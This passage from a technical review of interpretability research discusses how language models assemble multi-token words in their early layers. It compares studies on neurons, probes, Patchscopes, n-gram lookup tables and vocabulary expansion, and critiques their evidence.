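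Phrases are harder to tell apart in real text because the same word occurs in many of them. Suppose the model also had to recognize "social media" and assigned it to neuron C and a fifth neuron, E. Neuron C would then accept "social" as a first word, so "social factors" would activate both A and C, just as "prime factors" does. A model can make such errors rarer by using more neurons for each phrase. Gurnee and colleagues expect models to use well over the minimum number of neurons needed to tell phrases apart.

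### Large weights and negative biases

In the example, the bias of −1 keeps a neuron at zero unless both tokens match. When more features share the same space, they become more alike, and it takes larger weights and a more negative bias to separate them. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with $n$ mutually exclusive features placed at equal distances around a circle of radius $\alpha$. Each feature has a detector whose input weights point to its place on the circle. If feature $i$ is present, the detector for feature $j$ computes

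$$\text{ReLU}\left(\alpha^2 \cos\frac{2\pi |i-j|}{n} + b\right).$$

The right detector should give 1 and its nearest neighbors 0. The difference between the two inputs, $\alpha^2 - \alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n)$, must therefore be 1, which gives

$$\alpha^2 = \frac{1}{1 - \cos(2\pi/n)}, \qquad b = 1 - \alpha^2.$$

In this construction, two dimensions can hold any number of features if the weights are large enough and the biases negative enough. With four features, the weights have length 1 and the bias is 0. With eight, the length is about 1.8 and the bias is −2.4. With 100, the length is about 22.5 and the bias is −506.

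To look for this pattern in the Pythia models, the team multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. The early layers stood out, and the team concluded that the first quarter of MLP layers uses substantially more superposition than the rest.

The link between the weights and superposition is at most suggestive. The circle has one detector for every feature, so it shows how to store many features in few dimensions, but not how to compute them with fewer neurons than features. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that something other than superposition might explain the weights.

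### Detectors in OPT models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) found neurons that look much more specialized. They studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is often exactly zero, and they recorded only whether each neuron was active.

They called a neuron a token detector if each of a group of up to five tokens activates it at least 95% of the time, and the group accounts for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model has 5,351 of these neurons. The tokens in a group are usually variants of the same word, with different capitalization or endings, or with and without a leading space. Different layers mostly cover different tokens. No layer of the largest model covers more than about 1,500, but together they cover over 10,000.

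Using the same 95% conditions and allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron, Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to particular sequences of three tokens. Unlike token detectors, which need only the current token, these neurons combine information from several tokens. Larger models have more of them, and the number of sequences they cover jumps at 30 billion parameters.

The two studies disagree about whether neurons are scarce in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues think that token sequences far outnumber neurons there, so sequences have to share neurons. Voita and colleagues think that early layers deal with a limited number of simple patterns, so a large model can dedicate neurons to some of them. They also found that many early neurons stayed inactive across more than 20 million tokens of text, including over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model. If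 neurons were scarce, it would be odd for training to leave most of a layer unused.

The disagreement may come partly from the amount of text examined. Voita and colleagues identified detectors on a little over 5 million tokens, while the range of sequences that activate neuron 111 was observed over 300 million. Most three-token sequences are rare, so a neuron that seems specialized or unused in the smaller sample might respond to other sequences in a larger one. The models also differ. The largest OPT model is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model in the other study, and ReLU neurons that are never active receive no training signal, so they can stay unused even if the model could use them. Both accounts may also be right about different neurons, since the 5,351 token detectors are well under 1% of the neurons in the largest OPT model.

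Many token detectors also have outputs that point away from the vectors of the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues found this for over 80% of token detectors by comparing each neuron's output weights with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. Random vectors would point away about half the time. The same outputs often point toward likely next tokens. Such neurons might contribute to token erasure, the loss of readable information about separate tokens over the early layers. However, the 80% figure applies only to detectors of single tokens and comes from reading the weights, not from switching the neurons off.

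### Stored words or combined tokens

How an MLP layer produces a whole word is in dispute. The output of the layer is a weighted sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_k a_k v_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ and $v_k$ is its vector of output weights. On one view, this is a lookup. The input weights of a neuron act as a key that matches a pattern such as "Trend|ing", and the output weights are the stored value, a vector for "Trending". On the other view, no part of the layer stores the word, and many general-purpose neurons together compute its vector from the vectors of its tokens.

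Kaplan and colleagues argue for retrieval. Their ablations showed how much a few MLP outputs matter, and they also looked at when those outputs appear. They applied the logit lens to each MLP output for words with typos, such as "develoment", and found the correct word in at least one layer for 70% of them. The correct word appeared in the MLP outputs a few layers before it appeared in the residual stream, as one would expect if the MLP layers put it there.

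None of this shows that the model stored the word. Kaplan and colleagues deleted the output of whole layers, each of which sums the contributions of thousands of neurons. An output that resembles "eating" could be a stored vector for that word or the result of a general operation that combines any verb with "ing". Ablating layers on suffixed words can't distinguish these possibilities, because "ing", "ion" and "est" attach to many words in a fairly regular way.

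Busigin and Pinter argue for continuous combination, because canonicity changed smoothly when they scaled the Layer 1 MLP's output. But a perfect lookup would give the same result. Suppose a single neuron recognizes the word and adds a stored vector $v$ to the rest of the residual stream, $r$. Scaling the output by a factor $s$ gives $r + sv$. If $r$ and $v$ have the same length and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between this vector and the intended result, $r + v$, is

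$$\frac{1 + s}{\sqrt{2(1 + s^2)}}.$$

| Scaling factor $s$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The similarity rises smoothly to its maximum at the normal strength and then declines, as Busigin and Pinter observed. The neuron responded in an all-or-nothing way, but the scaling was applied after that response, so the curve couldn't show it. A sudden step could still have appeared if later layers detected the word only above a certain strength. The smooth curve is therefore evidence about those later layers more than about the Layer 1 MLP.

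Scaling the signal that enters the MLP would be a better test, but it might still be inconclusive. If 100 neurons each stored part of a word and became active at slightly different signal strengths, the total would rise in 100 small steps and look like a smooth curve. This would fit Kaplan and colleagues' description of the inner lexicon as "soft", meaning that several vectors together form a word and more than one layer may store it.

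The two positions are thus closer than they seem, and the compound-word neurons fall between them. The sum of the three neurons picks out one phrase, as a lookup would, but none of the neurons responds only to that phrase. Gurnee and colleagues also note that one detector could serve more than one purpose. A neuron that recognizes "Eiffel Tower" might add both the identity of the name and the fact that the tower is in Paris.

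Other findings complicate the idea of a simple dictionary of words. According to *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), models tend to assemble the beginnings of a word step by step before forming the whole word, so a dictionary would also need entries for parts of words. These parts don't have fixed vectors, since "the" produces different internal vectors in "they" and "either". Voita and colleagues found that some MLP neurons respond to a token's position regardless of the text. In Layer 1 of the smallest OPT model, ten such neurons together cover every position. This shows that MLP layers do more than look up text patterns, but it doesn't show how they form words.

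A more direct test would switch off the neurons that respond most to one word, such as "folder", and check which other words the model then handles worse. If the layer stores words separately, the model should fail on "folder" but still handle "holder" and "food" normally. If the layer combines tokens by general rules, the model should also get worse at words that share tokens with "folder". Superposition would make the result harder to interpret, because the same neurons also help process many unrelated words.

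### A model with a built-in n-gram table

Short token sequences explain a good deal of what language models predict. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Nguyen in which rules built from n-grams in the training data matched a model's top prediction up to 68 to 79% of the time. The study chose the best rule separately for each prediction, which makes matches more likely. If recognizing common sequences takes up much of the early layers' capacity, a model given a ready-made table of those sequences should be able to use that capacity for something else.

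Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a table. Most of the team works at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Their module, called Engram, takes the last few tokens at each position and performs four steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
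2. It converts each n-gram that ends at the current position into several row numbers, using fixed formulas called hash functions, and fetches the vector in each of those rows from a separate table.
3. It compares the fetched vectors, joined into one, with the residual stream and computes a gate between 0 and 1. If the n-gram doesn't fit the context, the gate is close to 0 and suppresses the result.
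4. It mixes in the results from a few earlier positions and adds the total to the residual stream.

The fetching step needs only the tokens themselves, so no attention head has to bring the earlier pieces to the last token. The tables also resemble superposition, because there are far more n-grams than rows and unrelated n-grams often share a row, much as unrelated phrases share a neuron. Having several tables makes up for this. If each table had a million rows, two given n-grams would share a row in a given table about once in a million cases, but in both of two tables only about once in a trillion.

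Cheng and colleagues added the module to a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. They removed some experts to make room for the table, so both versions had 27 billion parameters and needed the same amount of computation per token. The version with the table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. On a test that requires finding several items in a long text, it scored 97.0, compared with 84.2 for the version without the table.

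The table could replace only part of the MLP capacity. In smaller models, the best results came from giving it 20 to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any given token. In a model with about 10 billion parameters, this reduced the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table a much larger share made the model worse again, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to having less computation that depends on context.

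They conclude that Engram means the early layers don't have to reconstruct fixed patterns, which makes the network effectively deeper. They support this with the logit lens and CKA, which measures how similar the internal vectors of two layers are. They also find that the module helps more when placed early in the network, where detokenization normally happens. The large gains in reasoning and long-text search fit this explanation too, since a table of short phrases can't contain the answers to such tasks.

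The evidence that Engram's lookup table relieves early layers of joining tokens is indirect. The logit lens shows how close a layer is to the final prediction, and CKA shows which layers resemble each other. Neither measures whether early heads and neurons have stopped joining tokens. The table might also help by suggesting likely next tokens, which would make the prediction emerge in an earlier layer even if the early layers still joined tokens as much as before. And even if a table can take over this work, ordinary models may not do it by lookup. Repeating Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments on models with and without Engram would show whether the Layer 1 attention and MLP outputs matter less for word formation when the table is available.

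## Reading the whole word from its last token, and words that never form

If early layers join the tokens of a word, the word should be recognizable from the vector at its last token alone. Kaplan and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B. They first checked whether the last-token vectors of words differ from those of gibberish, then tried to read individual words from the vectors, and finally used them as new vocabulary entries.

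### Words and shuffled nonwords

The first test used 10,000 distinct English words from the Gutenberg corpus, a collection of books. The tokenizer splits 53% of them into two tokens, 37% into three and the rest into four. To make nonwords, Kaplan and colleagues shuffled tokens between words but kept each token in the kind of position where it normally occurs, so the "ing" from "directing" would still come at the end of a nonword. This keeps a classifier from succeeding just by learning which tokens real words end in.

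The classifier labels a new vector using the labels of the four closest training vectors. It used 80% of the data as training examples and was tested on the rest, where guessing would be right half the time. At the last token, accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose between layers 2 and 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13, and fell slightly after layer 20. The low initial accuracy suggests that the last token alone carries little information about the label, so the later accuracy must depend on information that attention brought from earlier tokens. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed a similar pattern.

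The classifier might still be detecting familiar sequences of tokens rather than words. To check, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the next-to-last token of words with at least three tokens, such as the "h" in "un|h|appiness". The tokens up to that point also occur together often but don't complete the word, and the classifier's accuracy there reached only 61%.

This control rules out the idea that any familiar run of tokens produces the signal, but not the idea that the model recognizes familiar complete sequences, because every common word is one. The comparison is also uneven because the next-to-last position has one less token of context, and the control leaves out the two-token words that make up half of the main test. Frequent pairs that don't form a word, such as "of the", would better distinguish recognizing words from recognizing familiar sequences.

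The classifier's mistakes suggest that words and nonwords differ in degree. It classified "Unitarianism" as a nonword and "quadruropic" as a word. Kaplan and colleagues found that the real words it rejected were often rare and complex, while the nonwords it accepted typically resembled real words.

### Identifying the original word

Telling words from nonwords doesn't require knowing which word is present. To test whether a model identifies the word, Kaplan and colleagues randomly split single-token words from Wikipedia articles into two to five tokens, so that "cats" might become "ca" and "ts". They kept the 100 tokens before each word. At every layer, they used the logit lens with input embeddings to find the vocabulary entry closest to the vector at the word's last token. They counted a success only if that entry was the original word.

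The success rate began to rise after layer 4, was high from layer 8 and peaked at over 80% in layer 15. The lens recovered 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. The rates were only slightly lower without the preceding text, so the model can't have inferred most of the words from context.

After the peak, the rate fell, possibly because the vector was turning into a prediction of the next token. This drop is consistent with the high canonicity of good splits at Layer 30. Canonicity compares the split word with the intact word at the same layer, and by then the intact word's vector has presumably moved away from its own embedding too.

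Yang and colleagues tested whether models use the words that the lens recovers. They split their questions into single characters and, at the characters of each word, removed the part of the residual stream that pointed along the word's output embedding, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal began in the early layers, where words first become recoverable, and barely changed when it began in late layers.

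The most informative result came from Llama-3.2-3B, where removing the quarter of words that the model recovers early did a lot of damage, but removal in the later layers, where most of the others appear, made little difference. A late peak in the lens can therefore reflect representations that the model no longer needs for the task. One weakness is that Yang and colleagues detected words with input embeddings but removed the directions of output embeddings, which are separate vectors in Qwen2.5-7B.

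### Misspelled words

A misspelling also changes how a word splits into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues misspelled words by swapping two neighboring letters, deleting a letter or inserting one. "Develpoment", for example, becomes [de, vel, p, oment]. At the best layer, again around layer 15, the lens matched about 40% of the misspelled words to the correct word. It matched 66% in at least one layer.

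The lower rate could come from the wrong letters or from an unusually bad split. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated these two effects. They gave models definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word ("cygnet"), using only definitions that each model had answered correctly. They then inserted a random character into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". As a control, they split the correct spelling into the same number of tokens, "y" and "oung". A neuron's typo score was

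$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right),$$

where each $s_n$ is the neuron's average activation on one version of the data. A high score means that the neuron responds to the typo itself and not just to the changed split.

The highest-scoring 0.5% of neurons were spread over much of the network. Gemma 2 had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. All three families also had many in the middle layers, which Tsuji and colleagues associate with using wider context. Repairing a misspelling therefore seems to take more than joining neighboring tokens, which would help explain why the lens finds fewer misspelled words.

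However, these neurons aren't specialized for typos. When Tsuji and colleagues switched them off in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on definitions with one typo fell from 86% to 73%, but accuracy on clean definitions fell by a similar amount, from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect in either case.

The 86% result also shows that models can often handle typos. They may do so without producing a vector that resembles the correct word's embedding, since the rest of a definition can make up for one misspelled word.

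### Repeating a word from one vector

The logit lens can't identify words that the tokenizer itself splits, so Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes for these. They counted a success when the model wrote out all of a word's tokens given only the vector at the word's last token.

The success rate rose steeply around layers 3 and 4. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the word in 64% of cases, and with vectors from later layers the rate declined. The model repeated 77.4% of the words when given the vector from at least one layer, and it never repeated the other 22.6%.

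The model had never received such vectors as input during training, so the 64% is strong evidence that a single vector often contains enough to reproduce the whole word. But repeating a word requires only its tokens, so a vector that stored "un", "h" and "appiness" in order would pass the test even if the model had never combined them into one meaning. The model can also guess the word from its last token, since few English words end in "appiness". Asking the model to define the word would be a harder test.

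### Why studies disagree about the layer

Experiments on Llama-2-7B place detokenization anywhere from layer 2 to layer 15, mainly because they apply different tests to the vector at the last token.

| Method | What counts as success | Words | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the residual stream | The patch closes 80% of the gap to the successful word | Single-token words cut in two | 2 |
| Patchscopes | The model writes out the word | Words the tokenizer splits | Rises at 3–4, peaks at 5–7 |
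| Nearest-neighbor classifier | Words and nonwords have different neighbors | Words the tokenizer splits | Rises from 2 to 6, peaks at 13 |
| Logit lens with input embeddings | The word's embedding is the closest of all | Single-token words cut into 2–5 pieces | High from 8, peaks at 15 |

Patching requires the least information in the vector, only enough for the remaining layers to finish forming the word. Patchscopes also relies on the model to process the vector further, but it moves the vector to the input of Layer 0, so the first layers must be able to read the information. The word's earlier tokens are also no longer available there.

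The logit lens allows no further processing. Suppose the vector at "ts" in "ca|ts" is 1 times the embedding of "ts" plus 0.8 times the embedding of "cats", where the two embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles. The lens then gives "ts" a score of 1 and "cats" a score of 0.8, so it returns "ts". If later layers raise the 0.8 to 1.2, the lens returns "cats". The word seems to appear suddenly, although most of the information was already there. If the model represented "cats" in a direction unrelated to its embedding, the lens would not detect it.

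The classifier requires the representations of words to be generally closer to one another than to those of nonwords, but they don't have to resemble any embedding. This separation may take longer to develop than the identity of any one word.

The results also differ because the studies used different samples, some with natural splits and others with artificial ones, with or without surrounding text. Layer numbering may account for one layer of the difference. Kaplan and colleagues describe the classifier's results up to layer 32 in a model whose last block is Layer 31, so their layer 13 is probably the output of Layer 12.

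Asking which layer a word forms at is therefore misleading. The last position usually contains the information needed for a two-token word by Layer 2, but its vector most closely resembles a vocabulary entry more than ten layers later.

### Words that Patchscopes can't recover

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words the model never repeated may be missing from its inner lexicon. Differences between kinds of text support this. When they later searched for words to add to the vocabulary, Patchscopes recovered about 10,100 of 14,100 words from English Wikipedia and 5,400 of 9,500 from biomedical abstracts, but only 700 of 4,400 from Arabic Wikipedia. Although each Arabic candidate occurred at least 50 times in the test text, the model apparently hadn't learned to treat most of them as units.

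But a model may also recognize a word and fail to repeat it. *Defragmenting Language Models*, which applied Patchscopes to 14 languages, found an example in the Qwen3.5 family. Larger models generally recovered more words, but the 4-billion-parameter model recovered fewer than its size would suggest. The team examined the outputs for small samples of Gujarati and Odia words, 20 that only the 2-billion-parameter model had recovered and 20 that only the 4-billion-parameter model had.

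For nearly half of the Gujarati words and 30% of the Odia words, the 4-billion-parameter model at some layer produced reasoning text or instructions that weren't in the prompt. The smaller model never did this, and about 90% of its outputs followed the repetition pattern, compared with about 65% for the larger model. The team considers this preliminary evidence that a tendency to reason before answering interferes with the test.

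The 22.6% may include words that Llama-2-7B formed but didn't repeat, and it leaves out words that the model repeated by guessing from the last token, so it isn't a count of the words that the model fails to form.

### A direction that predicts failure

Artificial splits offer another way to study failure, because canonicity measures how close the model comes to the intact word. Busigin and Pinter asked whether the early layers already reveal if a split will succeed. They ranked two-token splits by canonicity and averaged the last-token vectors at the output of Layer 2 for the best fifth and the worst fifth. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

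$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

The score of a new split is the projection of its vector onto $\hat d$. Busigin and Pinter used the AUROC to measure how well these scores separate the two groups. They kept all splits of the same word together, so no word was in both the training and the test data.

| Direction fitted on | Tested on | AUROC |
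|---|---|---|
| Words alone | Words alone | 0.94 |
| Words in Wikipedia sentences | Words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.97 |
| Words alone | New words in Wikipedia sentences | 0.91 |

Across the twelve models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words alone and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. With shuffled labels, it fell to about 0.5, the chance level. The direction fitted on words alone transfers well in early layers but less well in deeper ones, where the last position also holds information from the rest of the sentence.

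These figures are higher than they would be for all splits, because Busigin and Pinter discarded the middle 60%, so the direction only had to separate clear successes from clear failures. If canonicity and the score roughly followed a joint normal distribution, an AUROC of 0.94 between the top and bottom fifths would imply a correlation of about 0.65. Comparing the better half of all splits with the worse half would then give an AUROC of only about 0.80. Similarly, 0.97 would become about 0.84, and 0.91 about 0.77. These values are still far better than chance, but a warning system based on the direction would make many more mistakes across all splits than on the top and bottom fifths alone.

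It's also unclear how much of the prediction comes from the last token alone. Failed splits such as "show|n" and "advance|d" often end in a short piece, and the vector at Layer 2 still contains a lot of information about that piece, which the predictor could use. Keeping the splits of each word together doesn't prevent this, because many words can end in "n" or "d". A predictor trained only on the last token's embedding would be a useful baseline. The AUROC rises over the first layers before leveling off around Layer 2, so the early computation seems to contribute to the prediction.

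Busigin and Pinter propose using such a predictor to flag tokenization failures before a model writes its answer, or to compare tokenizers. Both uses require it to work on words that have no single-token form, but canonicity can't provide labels for testing it on those words.

### Assembled vectors as vocabulary entries

If the vector at the last token represents the whole word, it should be possible to give that vector to the model in place of the word's tokens. Kaplan and colleagues tried this by adding new words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary in three steps:

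1. They used Patchscopes to find the earliest layer from which the model could repeat the word, and took the last-token vector from that layer. Words that the model never repeated stayed out of the vocabulary.
2. They converted this vector into an input embedding, and separately into an output embedding, so that the model could both read and write the new entry.
3. They adjusted the new entries in a short training run on 20 million tokens, which took up to 30 minutes on one GPU. The rest of the model stayed fixed.

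The conversion in the second step has to bring a vector from the middle of the network into the form that the first layer expects. Kaplan and colleagues learned it from the existing vocabulary. For each token $t$, they took its vector $h_\ell(t)$ at the same layer $\ell$ and its input embedding $e_t$, and looked for the matrix that best maps one to the other:

$$T_\ell = \arg\min_T \sum_t \lVert T h_\ell(t) - e_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad T^\top T = I$$

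The condition on the right lets the matrix rotate and reflect vectors but not stretch them. The matrix was fitted without any of the new words, so it can't contain anything specific to them.

As a baseline, Kaplan and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a word's tokens and put the result through the same short training. They then measured how often each model's top prediction for the next token was correct.

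| Text and prediction | Original model | Averaged embeddings | Assembled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: new entry | – | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| English: new entry or the word's old first token | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| English: all tokens | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Arabic: new entry | – | 11.7% | 40.2% |
| Arabic: new entry or the word's old first token | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| Arabic: all tokens | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

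The assembled vectors nearly preserved the model's overall accuracy and shortened the text by 10.5% in English and 14.5% in Arabic. Averaging did considerable harm, especially in Arabic. In English, the expanded model was somewhat worse than the original at predicting the new words and often still predicted the old first token. The Arabic result covers only about 700 frequent words that had already passed the Patchscopes test.

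### Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese

New vocabulary entries would help most in languages where the tokenizer splits words into many pieces. With Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokenizer, the same content takes about 4 times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, 7 times as many in Gujarati, 9 times in Burmese and 10 times in Odia. *Defragmenting Language Models* tested Kaplan and colleagues' method in these languages and ten others.

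The usual way to choose new entries is to continue byte-pair encoding on text in the target language, which adds the most frequent sequences. The team compared this with adding only words that Patchscopes could recover. With the same number of new entries, choosing by frequency split texts into fewer tokens but could severely damage the model's performance, lowering its score on an Odia topic-classification test by as much as 60 points. Choosing words with Patchscopes gave a better trade-off between token count and accuracy, even when the team used averaged embeddings for them. Much of the benefit therefore comes from selecting words that the model already recognizes.

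For the same words, the team then compared assembled vectors with random embeddings, averaged embeddings and FOCUS, which combines the embeddings of existing tokens with similar meanings. It briefly trained each set of new embeddings and kept the rest of the model fixed. Assembled vectors gave the best results in most languages with non-Latin scripts, by about 20 points in several, while averaging was best in languages with Latin scripts. Assembled vectors also did poorly in languages the model doesn't officially support, such as Amharic. The team attributes this to the model's internal vectors being weaker in languages it wasn't trained on.

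Patchscopes failed to recover at least a third of the candidate words in the low-resource languages. To get more entries, the team developed FragMend, which also adds parts of words. FragMend relies on the finding that models assemble a word from the beginning. For "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into [L, ay, la], Patchscopes recovered "Lay" at the second token in the first layer and the whole name at the last token in the fifth. FragMend found two to three times as many entries as the method restricted to whole words.

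The table compares the two methods with the original model on topic classification and on a reading test with four answer choices.

| Language | Topics: original | Topics: whole words | Topics: FragMend | Reading: original | Reading: whole words | Reading: FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 71.2 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 47.6 |
| Gujarati | 82.8 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
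| Odia | 86.0 | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Burmese | 81.9 | 82.6 | 79.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |

The team describes FragMend's losses as modest, which is fair for topic classification but not for reading comprehension, where it scored 19 points below the original model in Odia and 14 points below in Burmese. A topic can be clear from a few words, but questions about a passage depend on details, so the new entries seem to preserve a word's general meaning better than its exact meaning.

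Fragments can also interfere with the tokenizer, which gives new entries priority over old ones. If "elop" becomes an entry, a tokenizer that used to split "development" into [deve, lop, ment] may now split it into [de, v, elop, ment], which is one token longer. FragMend therefore excludes entries of fewer than three characters. In Gujarati, this rule alone raised the reading score from 55.0 to 68.2.

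Assembled vectors have less of an advantage when the model has to write the new words. In translation from English to Odia, they scored 35.6 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Averaged embeddings scored 36.9 and the original model 38.0. In Gujarati and Burmese, the two kinds of embedding scored almost the same. The team puts little trust in these scores because chrF++ penalizes synonyms. The team also found that the expanded models underuse their new entries when writing. In most of the non-Latin-script languages, they achieved less than half of the possible reduction in tokens.

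### What a working entry shows

The comparison with averaging is the most useful of these results for understanding detokenization. Both kinds of embedding went through the same training, so the difference must come from the starting vectors. An average contains no information about the order of the tokens or what the early layers computed from them. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) gives the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into [_pal, at, able]. The embeddings of these pieces contain little information about taste, so the model's attention and MLP layers have to supply the meaning. The assembled vectors evidently contain some of what those layers add.

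The training step makes it harder to tell how much the assembled vectors contributed. Kaplan and colleagues adjusted all new input embeddings with one shared 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Such a matrix can map 700 different vectors to almost any 700 targets, so in principle it could have learned each Arabic word separately. The averaged embeddings were adjusted in the same way but did much worse, which suggests that the assembled vectors were at least a much better starting point.

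Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, added 25,600 Hindi tokens to an NVIDIA model and compared more than 20 ways of initializing them, but did not test assembled vectors. The model's loss before training did not reliably predict which method would do best after longer training, but a 50-step run predicted it well. Weighted and unweighted averages of a word's pieces did better than the other methods. It is still unknown whether assembled vectors would keep their lead over averages in a training run the size of this study's.

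A working entry also doesn't have to be a vector that the model builds by itself. Dobler and colleagues never copy the vector at the last token. They train a new embedding $e^*$ so that the tokens after the word end up with nearly the same internal vectors as when the model reads the original pieces:

$$\min_{e^*} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert H_{e^*,i} - H_j \rVert^2\right]$$

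Here $\mathcal{M}$ pairs each later token's position $i$ in the shortened text with its position $j$ in the original, $H$ denotes the last-layer vectors, and the average is over up to 25 short passages per word. On biomedical tests with eight models, the average score was 66.5 with the original tokenization, 64.6 with the trained embeddings, 60.8 with averaged embeddings and 57.5 with random ones.

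One vector can therefore replace most of what several tokens contribute, whether it is taken from inside the model or learned in training. Kaplan and colleagues' experiments also show that the model often builds such a usable vector at the last token. They don't show that later layers rely on that vector alone in ordinary text, because the experiments replace the word's tokens with a single new vocabulary entry. Normally the earlier tokens are still in the input, and later positions can attend to them directly.

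## What happens to the information about the separate tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a word's separate tokens from the vector at its last token. For names and split words, the probes became worse at identifying the earlier tokens, and even the last token itself, within roughly the first third of the network. They call this drop in accuracy token erasure. They had expected that the position of "Wars" in "Star Wars" might carry some encoding of "Star".

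### Probes for neighboring tokens

Each probe takes the residual stream at one position and layer and predicts the token at a fixed offset. Offset 0 is the current token, −1 to −3 are the three tokens before it, and +1 is the next one. The probe computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Feucht and colleagues trained one probe for each offset at every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as well as at the embeddings and the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model. Each probe took six to eight hours to train on one GPU.

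The training text was a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, which is small for probes of this size. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each probe has about 131 million weights, and each token is the right answer 13 times on average. For Llama-3, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the average is about three.

Some information about the tokens normally fades with depth at any position. On 273,000 unseen tokens from the Pile, the probes for Llama-2 gradually got worse at identifying the current and previous tokens in deeper layers, and better at identifying the next one. In other models the change comes late. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) reports that in an ordinary 12-layer transformer, the loss of a previous-token probe was still 2.16 at Layer 9 and rose to 3.98 at Layer 11. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, the typical probability the probe gave the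 right token fell from about 12% to 2%.

### The drop at the ends of names and words

Feucht and colleagues first tested the probes on CounterFact, a set of factual statements such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". They kept the 5,063 prompts that Llama-2-7B completed correctly and compared the last token of each subject with all other tokens. At the last tokens, the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell steeply in the early layers, but it did not at the other tokens. Llama-3-8B gave a similar result on 5,495 prompts. Names in Wikipedia articles did too, which rules out CounterFact's short sentence templates as the cause.

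The same drop appeared at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles, but this is weaker evidence than the names. Feucht and colleagues found the words by splitting the text at spaces. Taken literally, that rule counts "together," with its comma as a two-token word. The multi-token words would also fill at least 161,000 of the sample's roughly 256,000 tokens, which is hard to believe unless punctuation was counted as part of words. A comma can carry a summary of a whole clause, so the residual stream there may lose information about nearby tokens for reasons unrelated to forming a word.

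It isn't entirely clear whether the drop is limited to last tokens. The paper's main text describes it as absent from a subject's first and middle tokens, but an appendix describes it as present there and less drastic. It's safest to treat the difference between the last token and the earlier ones as one of degree.

The drop appeared for subjects of two or three tokens, but at single-token subjects the probes identified the previous token nearly 100% of the time, more often than at tokens outside the subject. In both cases the probed token is the last one in a name, so information about the previous token seems to fade only when that token belongs to the same name. Part of the difference may arise because the word before a one-token name is often common and easy for a probe to identify. The middle tokens of longer names are a better control, because the token before them is also part of a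 name, and there the drop is weaker or absent.

### Had the probes seen enough names?

Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the effect arose because their probes were trained on too few names. First, a shortage of names should also have hurt accuracy at the first and middle tokens of names. Second, the median number of times the test sequences occurred in the training text was zero for both subjects and non-subjects, and the effect remained after they removed the few non-subject sequences that occurred often.

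This makes a plain shortage unlikely. But most of the training examples came from ordinary positions, so the probes learned where the model stores the previous token at those positions. If the model stores it somewhere else at the end of a word, the probes would fail there even if no information had been lost.

### The erasure score

To find out which sequences a model treats as units, Feucht and colleagues turned the drop into a score. For position $t$ and offset $i$, they took the probability that the probe gives to the correct token $x_{t+i}$ and subtracted its value at Layer 9 from its value at Layer 1:

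$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}\big(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(1)}\big) - P_i^{(9)}\big(x_{t+i} \mid h_t^{(9)}\big)$$

A sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$ then has the score

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}} + \delta(q,0)}{2n+1},$$

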